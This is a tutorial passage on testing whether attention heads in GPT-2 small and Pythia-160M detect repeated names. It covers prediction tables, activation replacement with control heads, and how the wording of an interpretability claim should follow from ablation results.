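Suppose the target prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the head's attention from the second "John" to the first. Before looking at the results, the researcher also chooses a cutoff, such as a difference in attention of at least 0.2. Each name should appear equally often in each role, so that the head's preference for particular names can't produce the difference.

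The first row below is the narrow baseline for exploration. The other rows are for confirmation, with new names and templates.

| Words in the prompt | What changes | Predicted attention to the earlier word | Wording if the prediction fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name repeats | low | "attends to earlier names" |
| John and Mary … John | the first "John" moves | high | "attends to a repeated name in some positions" |
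| Mary and Jack … John | a similar name replaces the exact match | low | "attends to repeated or similar names" |
| the nurse and the doctor … the doctor | a noun repeats instead of a name | low | "attends to repeated words" |

If all four predictions hold, the researcher can say that the head "attends selectively to repeated names in these sentences". To calculate the smallest score, the researcher uses only the three rows with a low prediction and leaves out the second row because it keeps the repetition.

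The three heads in GPT-2 small that Balogh confirmed as repetition detectors would fail the test in the last row, because they respond to repeated nouns, verbs and adjectives as well as names. Their responses to near matches also differ. When "physician" replaced the second "doctor", L1H11 responded 29% as strongly as to an exact repetition, compared with 8% for L0H1 and 1% for L0H5. The description of L1H11 might therefore need to say "repeated or similar words".

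None of these results shows that the model uses the head. To test that, the researcher replaces the head's output at the second "John" with its output from the prompt containing "Alice", and does the same to control heads from the same layer. Any effect might come from removing the signal that "John" is repeated, inserting information about Alice, or disrupting the model in some other way.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole residual stream at the second name in several layers of Pythia-160M. At the low point in training, activations from a prompt with a third name raised the logit difference by 0.953. Random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920, so almost all of the effect came from disrupting the original activation, not from inserting another name. The test couldn't show that the lost information was about repetition.

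The replacement should also have less effect on prompts without a repeated name. Balogh tested this by ablating his four original candidate heads together. The table shows the change in *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error.

| Replacement | Sentences with a repeated word | Sentences without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Average | +9.3% | +13.0% |

With zeros, the heads seem to matter only for repetition. With averages, which Balogh considers the better method, they matter at least as much without it. The wording should therefore depend on the full pattern:

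| Result of replacing the head | Justified wording |
| --- | --- |
| no more damage than replacing control heads | "tracks repeated names, with no demonstrated effect on the output" |
| similar damage with and without a repeated name | "tracks repeated names and contributes to predictions in general" |
| more damage with a repeated name, but only for one kind of replacement | the same as above, naming the replacement that gave a specific effect |
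| more damage with a repeated name, and more than control heads, for every replacement | "helps the model process repeated names in these sentences" |

The first result needs a follow-up in GPT-2 small, because several of its heads detect repetition and could compensate if one is replaced. A researcher can replace these heads as a group and compare the damage with that from replacing control groups of the same size. This would show whether the model depends on detecting repetition, even if it doesn't depend on any single head.
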